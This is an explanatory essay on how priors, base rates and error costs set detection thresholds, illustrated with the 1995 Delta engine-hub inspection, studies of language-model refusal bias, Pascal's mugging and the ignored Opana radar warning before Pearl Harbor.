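# How learned priors can suppress evidence of rare hazards in AI perception and judgment

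## How a detector decides: signal, noise, prior and threshold

Detection means judging from imperfect evidence whether a condition is present. A radiologist does this with an X-ray image, and an automated car's software does it with camera frames. Here the condition is a hazard, something dangerous that someone wants reported. Because harmless things often look like hazards, a detector, human or machine, relies partly on a prior, which is the probability it gives to a hazard before it considers the present evidence. People acquire priors from experience, and AI systems acquire them from training data. Where hazards are rare, the prior favours "no hazard", which is usually correct.

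On 27 October 1995 an inspector at Delta Air Lines' maintenance base in Atlanta examined a titanium fan hub from a jet engine. Workers had coated the hub with a fluorescent dye that seeps into cracks, and the inspector looked for green glowing marks against a dark purple background. Most such marks are harmless. The inspector could not recall ever finding a crack in a hub of this model, and the supervisor knew of none at Delta. The hub went back into service. On 6 July 1996 it broke during a take-off from Pensacola, Florida, and debris killed two passengers, as Flight Safety Foundation's *MD-88 Has Uncontained Engine Failure on Takeoff Roll Following Fan-hub Fracture* (1998) recounts.

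In its 1998 accident report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the crack had been large enough to find. It ran for about 1.36 inches along the surface, a size that the method should catch more than 95 percent of the time. The investigators could not establish why nobody caught it. Dirt or trapped water may have kept the dye out, leaving little or nothing to see. If there was a mark, the low expectation of a crack might have led the inspector to "overlook or minimize the significance" of it. That expectation had some basis, because as far as anyone at Delta knew, every earlier mark on such a hub had been harmless. An inspector who rejected every marked hub would have discarded many sound ones. When should the expectation of no crack outweigh a faint mark?

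### Two curves and a threshold

Signal detection theory, the usual framework for this question, grew out of radar research. *The theory of signal detectability* (Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, 1954) examined how an observer should decide whether a fluctuating voltage is noise or a signal plus noise. *A decision-making theory of visual detection* (Tanner and Swets, 1954) applied the same thinking to people looking for faint lights.

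The theory reduces the evidence in each case to one number, x. For the hub, x might combine the mark's brightness and sharpness. Harmless cases vary in x because scratches and smears differ, and hazards vary too. Plotted by frequency, the harmless cases form one bell curve and the hazards form another, further to the right. The curves overlap, so a value of x in the overlap could come from a harmless case or a hazard.

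So the detector needs a cut-off, the threshold, which psychologists call the criterion. It reports a hazard only when x is above the threshold. Reporting a real hazard is a hit, and failing to report one is a miss. Reporting a harmless case as a hazard is a false alarm, and not reporting one is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of real hazards that the detector reports, the miss rate is the share it doesn't report, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it reports as hazards.

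How far apart the two curves lie is a separate matter. Discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. An experimenter can recover it from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, shows why the separation matters with two imaginary people in a memory test. One recognises 84 percent of the faces seen earlier and wrongly "recognises" 16 percent of new ones. The other scores 98 percent and 50 percent. By plain accuracy the first person is better, 84 percent against 74. But d′ is 2 for both. Their memories are equally good, and the second person simply has a threshold one standard deviation lower.

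The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies and d′ stays fixed. Lowering the threshold increases both hits and false alarms. Only a larger d′ lifts the whole curve towards the corner where the detector catches every hazard and raises no false alarms.

The same two quantities describe AI systems. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, treated unsafe requests to 13 language models as the hazards and refusals as the alarms. They then varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. The threshold averaged 0.30 standard deviations above the neutral midpoint with prompts that stressed refusal and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering, and it was lower with the refusal prompts in all 13 models.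 Effects on d′ were smaller and less consistent. The three proprietary models received only 28 to 30 requests each, so the evidence comes mostly from the ten open-weight models. In those, at least, telling a model to be careful mainly made it refuse more readily and did little to improve its ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones.

### Weighing the evidence against the prior

Where should the threshold go? The answer depends on the likelihood ratio (LR): how many times more probable the evidence is if the hazard is present than if it is absent. On the graph it is the height of the hazard curve at x divided by the height of the harmless curve. Put the peak of the harmless curve at 0 and the peak of the hazard curve at d′, with both curves one standard deviation wide. The formula that Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, a handbook chapter, derives for this case then reduces to

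ln LR = d′(x − d′/2)

The likelihood ratio is 1 midway between the peaks, so the evidence there supports signal and noise equally. With d′ = 2, each further standard deviation to the right multiplies the likelihood ratio by about 7.4.

Bayes' rule combines this with the prior. In odds form it is a single multiplication:

odds of a hazard after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

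Suppose that d′ is 2 and the threshold is midway, at x = 1. The hit rate is then about 84 percent and the false-alarm rate about 16 percent. Suppose also that the base rate, the actual share of cases in which the hazard is present, is 1 in 10,000. A million cases then include 100 hazards, of which the detector reports about 84, and 999,900 harmless cases, of which it reports about 158,600. Only about 1 alarm in 1,900 is true, and this share is the alarm's positive predictive value. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. An alarm is about 5.3 times (84/16) as probable with a hazard as without one, and multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9,999 by 5.3 gives odds of roughly 1 to 1,900.

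A stricter threshold makes each alarm more likely to be real, but the detector misses more hazards. In the table, d′ stays at 2 and the base rate at 1 in 10,000, and the threshold is measured from the peak of the harmless curve.

| Threshold (x) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 50% | about 1 in 5,100 |
| 1 | 84% | 16% | about 1 in 1,900 |
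| 2 | 50% | 2.3% | about 1 in 460 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.13% | about 1 in 86 |
| 5.6 | 0.016% | about 1 in 100 million | about 3 in 5 |

The last row shows the threshold for a detector that reports a hazard only when one is more likely than not. With prior odds of 1 to 9,999, the likelihood ratio has to exceed 9,999, which means x has to exceed 5.6. A typical hazard produces an x of 2. This detector makes fewer errors than any other with the same d′, but it finds only about one in 6,400 real hazards. It misses the rest even though it is working correctly, because at this d′ a detector minimizes errors by almost never reporting a hazard.

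A prior has less influence when the evidence is better. If d′ were 4, the same rule would set the threshold at 4.3 and catch about 38 percent of hazards, and roughly four in five alarms would be true. A prior that outweighs the evidence in a blurry image may therefore hardly matter with a sharp one.

All of this assumes that the prior matches the base rate. The two can differ, for example, when a detector learns its prior in one place and works in another. If the detector still assumes that the hazard is present in 1 case in 10,000 when it is actually present in 1 in 100, it will miss many more hazards than it should. With d′ back at 2, it would catch about one hazard in ten with the correct prior, but with the old prior it still catches only one in 6,400. Even a correct prior is enough to set the threshold only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and missing a cracked engine hub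 is plainly worse than raising a false alarm about one.

Landy reports that when an experimenter makes signals rarer or more common, people usually move their threshold in the right direction but not as far as the theory prescribes. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes a comparable test of six open-weight language models, each as a base model trained only to predict text and again after further training as an assistant. The models judged whether German texts came from a human or an AI, given a base rate stated in the prompt. Under Bayes' rule, when the stated prior log-odds change, the log-odds of the answer should change by the same amount. The base models shifted by less and most of the assistant versions by more. If this over-reaction carried over from judging authorship to detecting hazards, telling such an assistant that a danger is rare would make it discount the evidence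 more than the rarity warrants.

The numbers in the example also depend on the bell curves having equal widths. Gawron notes in *The Watching* (2019) that the psychologist Donald Broadbent doubted this in 1971, along with the idea that people can line up varied evidence on a single scale. His doubt about equal widths seems justified for language models. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), which treats a model's correct answers as the signal and its wrong ones as the noise, reports unequal widths in every model tested, in some cases with one curve nearly twice as wide as the other. Unequal widths matter most for rare hazards, because their thresholds lie far out in the tails. If the hazard curve in the example were twice as wide and nothing else changed, the more-likely-than-not rule would catch about 9 percent of hazards instead of 0.016 percent. The figure of one in 6,400 is therefore an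 illustration of how a prior works rather than a forecast for any real detector.

### Four ways a prior can cause a miss

The mechanism in the arithmetic above, a raised threshold, is well documented in people. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications between searches for rare targets (present in 1 to 30 percent of trials) and searches for targets present in about half of trials. People's threshold was much stricter when targets were rare, by a standardised difference of 1.8, and d′ showed no reliable change. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so the true average may be lower, but there is little doubt about the direction.

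A prior can also end the search early. Caruso and colleagues distinguish the threshold for calling an item a target from a quitting threshold, which determines how long someone looks before answering "nothing here". An item that nobody looks at produces no x, so a more lenient standard for judging marks would not help detect it. At Delta, inspecting a single hub took between 40 minutes and two hours, with repeated interruptions to turn the part or examine a mark, and the inspector may have resumed in the wrong place. The NTSB attributed this possibility more to reliance on memory than to expectation, and suggested plastic markers for holes already checked. Early quitting is also limited as an explanation. In *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) point out that someone watching a continuously changing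 display has no separate trials to quit.

In other cases the detector examines the hazard but cannot tell it apart from something else. This had already happened with the Delta hub before it entered service in 1990. A drill had overheated the wall of a bolt hole at the manufacturer, Volvo, causing the damage from which the crack later grew. Volvo's inspectors used an etching process that colours such flaws, and compared what they saw with templates of known defects. The NTSB found that the process could detect the damage, but the damage matched no template, and the hub passed. Manufacturers add a template for a defect after they have come across it, so a sufficiently rare defect has none.

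Something similar can happen inside a neural network. Fang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, describe "minority collapse", in which a few classes dominate the training data so strongly that the network gives all the rare classes equal probability whatever the input. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) extends the result to networks that learn by comparing examples. With one common class and the rest equally rare, and under a widely used training objective, collapse is certain once the common class makes up about 93 percent of the data. The rare classes merge with each other, not with the common one. A collapsed network might still detect that a mark is unusual, but d′ between a crack and an equally rare scratch would be zero, so no threshold could separate them.

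Finally, a detector can register the hazard and then discard it. Delta's procedure for a suspicious mark was to apply fresh developer powder, which draws dye out of a crack, and wait at least five minutes to see whether the mark came back. The inspector may have seen the glow and forgotten this check, or may have cut it short. A long history of marks that turned out not to be cracks makes the check look like a formality. Language models can also register information without reporting it. Laubrock trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states, and the classifiers distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly, even when the statements were negated. Several base models did not use this distinction in their answers. Laubrock does not attribute that gap to rarity, so the result shows only that a system can detect something internally without the detection reaching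 its output.

The remedies differ, and it is often unclear from the data which one applies. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research on long watches, warns that an observer who stops attending for part of a watch is hard to distinguish from one with a stricter threshold and a lower d′. If someone with a d′ of 2 and a neutral threshold looks at the display only half the time, their hit rate halves to 42 percent and their false-alarm rate to 8 percent. The standard formula then gives a d′ of 1.2 and a threshold 0.8 standard deviations above neutral, although neither the person's eyesight nor their standard of evidence has changed. At Delta there were no rates to analyse, only one missed crack, and the NTSB found that the cause lay in the cleaning and processing of the hub, in the inspector's failure to detect the crack, or in some combination of the two.

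## When a strong prior should outweigh weak evidence

A detector designed only to minimize the number of errors rarely reports a rare hazard, because misses and false alarms carry equal weight. For an engine hub, a false alarm leads to a second inspection or, at worst, to scrapping a sound hub, while a miss can kill people. Weighting errors by their consequences lowers the threshold for reporting a hazard, by an amount that depends on both the severity of those consequences and the prior.

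### Adding the costs

Call q the probability of a hazard after the detector has taken in the evidence. An alarm turns out to be false with probability 1 − q, so its expected cost is (1 − q) × the cost of a false alarm. Silence turns out to be a miss with probability q, so its expected cost is q × the cost of a miss. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

q/(1 − q) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

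By Bayes' rule the left-hand side equals the prior odds, p/(1 − p), times the likelihood ratio, so the detector should raise the alarm when

likelihood ratio > [(1 − p)/p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

Nowak (2011) derives the same rule in the lecture notes *Introduction to Detection Theory* by writing out a detector's total expected loss and assigning each possible reading to whichever answer adds less to it. No other assignment gives a lower expected loss.

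Both costs in the rule are differences. The cost of a miss is how much worse silence is than an alarm when the hazard is present, so it can be small even for a terrible hazard if nobody can do anything about it. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) illustrates the calculation with published figures for lead poisoning in the United States. An undetected case cost $6,159 and a detected one $4,361, so the cost of a miss was $1,798. A false alarm cost $168 and a correct all-clear $63, a difference of $105. A miss was therefore about 17 times as costly as a false alarm. With 12 percent of people affected, the likelihood ratio has to exceed only 0.43 to justify an alarm, so the best policy flags some people whose test results mildly favour health.

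With two bell curves of equal width, the rule puts the threshold at

x = d′/2 + (1/d′) × [ln((1 − p)/p) + ln(cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)]

In the formula for the decision threshold, the prior and the costs are separate terms that add together. Landy points out that these terms conflict for airport baggage screeners and radiologists, because rarity calls for a strict threshold and the cost of a miss calls for a lenient one. Landy also cites experiments in which the effects of priors and payoffs on people's thresholds did not add as the formula predicts. An inspector who is told that cracks are rare but deadly may therefore not adopt the threshold that those two facts together imply.

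### Working the rule at 1 in 10,000

The table applies the rule to a million cases, 100 of them hazards, with d′ at 2. Losses are in units of one false alarm. The last column gives the loss from never raising an alarm, which equals the loss from 100 misses.

| Cost of a miss | Threshold (x) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Total cost | Cost of never raising an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 0.016% | about 1 in 100 million | 99.99 | 100 |
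| 100 | 3.3 | 9.6% | 0.05% | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 2.15 | 44% | 1.6% | 71,700 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% | 317,000 | 1,000,000 |

If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, the detector misses about 99.98 percent of hazards. Over a million cases, it saves only about one two-hundredth of the cost of a single false alarm compared with having no detector. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the detector catches about 44 percent of hazards and reduces the total cost by 28 percent. At 10,000 times, it catches about 84 percent and reduces the cost by 68 percent. At that ratio, the cost of a miss almost exactly offsets the rarity of hazards. Always raising the alarm would cost as much as 999,900 false alarms and never raising it would cost as much as 1,000,000, so the decision depends almost entirely on the evidence.

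In the 1,000 row, the threshold is the best possible, yet the detector still misses more than half of the hazards. A lower threshold would catch more, but the extra false alarms would do more harm than the extra hits would prevent. So a high miss rate alone doesn't show that a threshold is badly set. Better evidence would reduce the misses: with d′ at 3 instead of 2 and errors weighted the same way, the best threshold catches 77 percent of hazards with 1.2 percent false alarms, and the combined harm from misses and false alarms falls by about half.

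### Believing one thing and doing another

At the 1,000 setting, a reading exactly on the threshold leaves the odds at 1,000 to 1 against a hazard. Across all alarms, about one in 360 is true. An inspector following this rule could pull a hub from service while correctly believing that it was almost certainly sound. The decision also depends on what would happen if that belief were wrong, so a low probability of a hazard is not always enough reason to leave the hub in service.

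Philosophers of science have disagreed about how far assessing evidence can be separated from judging the consequences of a mistake. Kaivanto and Steel trace the debate to Richard Rudner, who argued in 1953 that a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to judge how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought that declaring a drug free of a lethal ingredient requires stronger evidence than declaring a batch of belt buckles sound. Richard Jeffrey answered in 1956 that scientists should only report probabilities and leave acceptance to others. Jeffrey's approach would suit a detector whose readings go to someone who knows the consequences of a mistake, but not an inspector who has to stamp a part "pass" or "fail", since choosing the stamp involves a decision about those consequences.

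Kaivanto and Steel show that this decision can be inferred from the threshold. If the owner of the detector above sets the threshold at x = 3 because that produces a tolerable number of alarms, the likelihood ratio there is about 55, and dividing 9,999 by 55 gives about 183. The owner is therefore acting as if a miss were about 183 times as bad as a false alarm, though Kaivanto and Steel note that such implied values need not be anyone's motives.

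Estimates of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm also need checking. The tuberculosis example uses a 1971 estimate that a miss was 400 times as bad. That figure came from asking about a physician's own valuations, which included the physician's self-esteem and reputation with patients as well as the benefit to the patient and to society. Someone who weighed different considerations might well have given a different number. The cost of a false alarm also depends partly on the system's design, because a second look or a graded response costs less than scrapping a hub.

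### When the prior is zero, or comes from somewhere else

Strong enough evidence will pass any threshold, however strict, unless the prior is exactly zero. Two independent readings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, raise a prior of one in a million to about even odds. A prior of zero stays at zero, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised against giving a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to anything except truths and falsehoods of logic. He called this "Cromwell's rule", after Oliver Cromwell's 1650 letter to the Church of Scotland, which begged its readers to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". In Lindley's example, the idea that the moon is made of green cheese deserves a probability of perhaps one in a million, because someone who gave it zero would not be persuaded even by an army of astronauts bringing back samples.

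A prior of zero for a hazard such as an engine crack is usually an omission, since few people would choose it deliberately. A detector that chooses among a fixed list of explanations gives no probability to anything off the list. Volvo's inspectors, who had no template for the damage in the Delta hub, were close to that position. Rounding has the same effect. A table of failure rates to six decimal places shows 0.000000 for a failure that happens once in ten million flights. Lowering the penalty for false alarms doesn't help in these cases, so someone has to assign the missing possibility a probability above zero.

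A prior that is accurate for one population can also be wrong for another. In Kaivanto and Steel's tuberculosis example, the test has a d′ of 1. At the prevalence they use for the United States, 50 cases per 100,000 people, the best threshold catches 14 percent of cases and flags 1.6 percent of healthy people. In Zambia's Lusaka province, which had 870 cases per 100,000 in 2009, the best threshold catches 96 percent of cases but also flags 78 percent of healthy people. A clinic in Lusaka that used the American threshold would miss about 750 of every 870 cases, and its errors would cost more than three times as much as with the Lusaka threshold. Using the Lusaka threshold in the United States would cost nearly four times as much as never raising an alarm. Kaivanto and Steel hold the cost ratio constant across countries to isolate the effect of prevalence, but in practice it would differ too.

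If the score is a reliable likelihood ratio, the correction only requires putting the new base rate into the formula, but nobody knows that rate for the rarest hazards. *Removable Defects* (Qian, 2026), a preprint on specialised systems that hand over tasks they cannot do safely, divides the expected loss into three factors: how often a fatal case comes up, how often the detector misses one, and how much is lost when it misses. Qian advises designers to reduce the miss rate and cap the possible loss rather than rely on the first factor, because past records are a poor guide to how often extreme events happen. Qian also recommends that designers be able to move the threshold when the stakes change.

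Qian argues that reducing misses as the possible loss grows is feasible. If the loss becomes ten times larger, the miss rate must become ten times smaller, but the resources needed for detection grow only with the logarithm of the loss. That result comes from a theorem about accumulating independent evidence, so it doesn't apply to a detector that has only one blurry image. With d′ fixed at 2, reducing the miss rate to 1 percent means raising the alarm on 63 percent of harmless cases.

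### When the calculation behind the prior may be wrong

For many hazards there is no record to count, and the prior comes from an argument: a physical model, a fault tree, a chain of engineering estimates. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

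P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, and a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. Even if it is flawed, the reader thinks the chance of catastrophe is only 1 in 1,000. The case where the argument is sound then adds about one in a billion to the reader's overall estimate, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The estimate should therefore be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, with nearly all of it coming from the possibility of error.

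The prior can greatly change how many hazards a detector catches. Suppose that the detector's sensitivity, d′, is 2 and a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm. At the best threshold for each prior, the detector catches 0.7 percent of hazards if the prior is one in a billion and 84 percent if it is one in a million.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is probably an underestimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time, despite having every reason to be careful. Longer arguments also have more room for errors. One influential safety analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in New York State, used about 30 steps to put the risk of destroying the Earth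 below two in a billion per year of operation. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the reported risk.

The other number, the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, is much harder to defend, and the conclusion depends on it just as heavily. If it were one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the overall estimate would be only two in a billion, double the report's figure. Ord and colleagues admit that it is the hardest term to estimate. Their two best historical cases support different conclusions. In one, the flaw concealed a real danger. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

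The Brookhaven analysis also had a flaw. It relied on the Earth having survived natural cosmic-ray collisions, and overlooked that nobody would be around to notice if it hadn't. The accelerator ran for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original, so the analysis was right that the accelerator was safe even though its argument was flawed.

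Doubt about a risk estimate of one in a billion should push it upwards, because the true risk could be far higher but only slightly lower. With a moderate estimate, an error could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. More estimates help only if they can fail separately. Ord and colleagues praise a later analysis of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the accelerator at CERN near Geneva, for using three successive arguments. Black holes made there should evaporate. If they didn't, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, and charged ones would have had noticeable effects on the Earth and stars. If that argument also failed, the survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars would limit how fast black holes could grow. Three independent arguments, each with a 1 percent chance of failing, all fail one time in a million. If they share an assumption that has a 1 in 10,000 chance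 of being false, that assumption again accounts for most of the chance that they all fail.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a much smaller number for the LHC. In spoken remarks, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of that later analysis, put the probability of a black-hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if the chance of disaster were only one in a billion should his argument be wrong, the overall probability would be that low only if the chance of his argument being wrong were below 10⁻³¹. No human argument about a new experiment is that reliable. It may still be reasonable to run the experiment, but not on the basis of that number.

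### Pascal's mugging

Taken on its own, this reasoning seems to justify too much, because if no probability is ever zero and any reassuring argument may be flawed, a large enough threatened loss will pass any threshold. With p at 1 in 10,000, d′ at 2 and a miss a billion times as bad as a false alarm, the rule sets the threshold so low that the detector raises an alarm in all but about one in a million harmless cases. The alarm then carries almost no information, because the size of the stakes has determined the decision before anyone looks at the evidence.

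*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates this with a story. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal, and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return. Pascal puts the chance that this is true at one in 10 quadrillion, so the expected gain is 100 days. Because he is committed to maximising expected value, he hands over the wallet. In the terms of the alarm rule, the prior odds are 10¹⁶ to 1 against and the cost ratio is 10¹⁸ to 1 in favour, so any likelihood ratio above 0.01 is enough for the rule to favour handing it over. The promise would meet that threshold even if a liar were fifty times as likely as an honest magician to make it.

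The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), which raised the problem for an imagined AI that calculates expected utility. Such a program might give higher priors to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. But a few symbols can describe a number of victims too large to write out in full with all the atoms in the universe, so the stakes can grow much faster than the prior shrinks. A person would dismiss the threat. Yudkowsky worried that a program following its formula would not do so unless someone built in a check, and he could not say what that check should be.

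Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, recommends treating very small probabilities as zero whatever the stakes. That stops the mugger, but whether a risk gets ignored then depends on how it is divided up. A one-in-ten-million chance of disaster on a single flight may fall below the cut-off. Over ten million such flights, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 percent, yet an operator who dismissed each flight separately would never act. The policy also deliberately breaks Cromwell's rule. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, observes that excluding a possibility affects every other choice to which it is relevant, so someone who excludes it will not take any bet on it, however good the terms. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, adds that it is hard to find a principle that dismisses mainstream work on protecting the long-term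 future without also dismissing seat belts and safer nuclear reactors.

Another proposal is to limit how good or bad an outcome can be counted as. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) illustrate what this involves in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with a probability 0.1 percent lower, and so on. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the person holds a ticket for an unimaginably long life that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working. Anyone who stops trading along the way must accept that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a tiny drop in its probability, a view Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. The alternatives are to accept even the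 last trade, or to deny that a series of improvements must leave the person better off than at the start.

They find a ceiling especially hard to believe for bad outcomes, because further years of suffering don't seem to become less bad. A ceiling on harm would also mean that, beyond some number of deaths, an alarm system should give almost no extra weight to a disaster ten times as large. But the arguments for the mugger's conclusion are less secure than they look. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an essay on the same problem, derives that conclusion from several plausible principles, then shows that some of them contradict each other once a gamble can have infinitely many outcomes.

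One can also assign lower probabilities to larger promises. Bostrom's Pascal does this early in the story, when he thinks a promise of 20,000 livres is much less likely to be kept than a promise of 100. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a general version, the "leverage penalty". According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could penalise a hypothesis even when it is probable enough to deserve action. If astronomers tracked an asteroid on course for the Earth, a penalty based on the number of lives at stake would make their measurements less believable because so many people were in danger.

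The most useful reply for judging alarms is to ask what else might be true. Ord and colleagues use it against the complaint that their argument would forbid dropping a pencil. No known mechanism connects a dropped pencil with the end of the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal, and the two possibilities cancel. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), which is critical of CERN's reassurances, proposes similar requirements for acting on a huge expected loss: a lower bound on the probability, an upper bound on the impact, and a search for other hypotheses with as large a product of the two. Yudkowsky had already noticed that if the far-fetched possibilities don't cancel exactly, even a tiny difference is multiplied by the same enormous stakes. Since we can't count on exact cancellation, the approach is better for comparing warnings than for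 proving Pascal's mugger wrong.

The mugger's calculation could also be wrong. *Planning for Pascal’s Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues the story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities. If a 30-step argument for safety deserves suspicion, so does a made-up probability of one in 10 quadrillion. Pascal has no data to distinguish it from one in 10²⁰, and at the lower probability the expected gain is a hundredth of a day, so he should keep his wallet.

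None of these replies settles the problem in general, but most alarms don't need a general solution. The loss from a broken engine hub is limited to the aircraft and the people in and around it. Inspections and fracture tests can be used to estimate its probability, and inspecting a hub can prevent it through a known mechanism. High stakes alone do not make a warning a Pascal's mugging. EA Forum's reference entry *Pascal’s mugging* criticizes applying the label to any high-stakes case regardless of its probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes that point about AI, where the proposed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". Those probabilities are contested, but using them changes the calculation. At a prior of 1 in 100, with a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the likelihood ratio needed to justify an alarm is about 0.1, so the evidence would have to point about ten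 to one against the hazard before silence became the better choice.

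## Radar operators: warnings dismissed and false alarms recognised

Officers on watch for an attack have minutes to weigh a prior against a reading, without numbers and often from someone else's description of a screen. They can also wait and look again, an option the alarm rule does not include. Waiting does little harm when the danger is an hour away and the defenders need ten minutes to prepare, but it can be disastrous when they need more time than they have.

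### Opana Point, 7 December 1941

In December 1941 the US Army had five mobile radar sets working on Oahu, the Hawaiian island where the Pacific Fleet was moored in Pearl Harbor. Two privates, Joseph Lockard and George Elliott, ran the northernmost set, at Opana, from 4 a.m. on Sunday 7 December. Lockard had never attended a radar school and had learned on the equipment since August, and Elliott was even newer to the work. They were due to shut down at 7, but the truck taking them to breakfast had not arrived, so they left the set on for Elliott to practise.

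At 7:02 an echo appeared about 136 miles to the north. Lockard testified in 1944 that it was the largest he had ever seen, so large that he first suspected a fault (Army Pearl Harbor Board, *Testimony of First Lt. Joseph Lockard, Signal Corps, United States Army*). He checked the set, found nothing wrong and decided the echo came from aircraft. Elliott wanted to report it. He recalled that Lockard objected because their exercise had ended at seven, and that seven or eight minutes passed before they telephoned (Joint Committee on Pearl Harbor Attack, *Testimony of George E. Elliott, Jr*).

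Nobody answered the direct line to the information center at Fort Shafter, where the staff who plotted radar reports had just gone to breakfast. Elliott called the ordinary line and reached the switchboard operator, who found the only officer there, Lieutenant Kermit Tyler. Lockard gave Tyler the echo's direction, distance and apparent size, and Tyler told him not to worry about it. The two privates tracked the echo until reflections from the mountains hid it about 20 miles out. They were proud of having picked something up at such a range, so they took their log back to camp to show it off, and the bombing began shortly before eight.

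Tyler was a fighter pilot on his second training shift. A friend in the bomber force had told him that a local radio station played Hawaiian music without a break when bombers were flying in from the mainland, to guide them. Tyler had heard the music on his drive to work, according to the National WWII Museum's *Kermit Tyler*. Nobody had told him that a flight was due, but he said the music had made him suspect one in the Roberts Commission's *Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler, Air Corps, United States Army*, taken within weeks of the attack. According to a report by the Secretary of the Navy, in the record of the Joint Committee on Pearl Harbor Attack, Tyler instead took the echo for aircraft from the carrier *Enterprise*. About a dozen B-17 bombers were in fact approaching Oahu that morning.

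The direction of the echo could hardly show whether it came from the B-17s or from Japanese aircraft. The historian Frank notes in *The Three Missed Tactical Warnings That Could Have Made a Difference* (2021) that the two groups were by coincidence on similar tracks, which puts the likelihood ratio for the bearing somewhere near 1. Even so, Tyler had adjusted the B-17 explanation to keep it. He told the Roberts Commission that he had thought the bombers were off course and perhaps "working out some problem".

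The size of the echo was much better evidence. Frank writes that it meant at least 50 aircraft, and the first Japanese wave had 183. Lockard testified that he described the group as unusually large, and Tyler remembered hearing of "a large number", but neither of them mentioned a figure. Suppose Tyler had put the odds of an attack that morning at 1 to 10,000, and that an attack was 1,000 times as likely as friendly traffic to produce an echo of 50 or more aircraft. The odds would have become 1 to 10. The aircraft would still probably have been friendly, but a one-in-eleven chance of an air raid would have been ample reason to telephone a warning.

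Tyler could have asked the operators how many aircraft they had detected and the bomber command how many it was expecting, but he called nobody. Officers from the Navy and the bomber command were meant to be at the center to make such checks routine by identifying their own aircraft's echoes, but those posts were empty. The National Park Service's *Opana Mobile Radar Site* quotes Tyler as later saying, "We had no identification people on staff yet." Kenneth Bergquist, the major who was training the center's officers, had pressed for the missing staff at a conference on 24 November. In the Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Testimony of Colonel Kenneth P. Bergquist*, he recalled a general's stock reply that they "couldn't be spared". After the attack he got what he wanted immediately. Bergquist had also expected trainees to call him if they ran into trouble, but could not remember telling them so.

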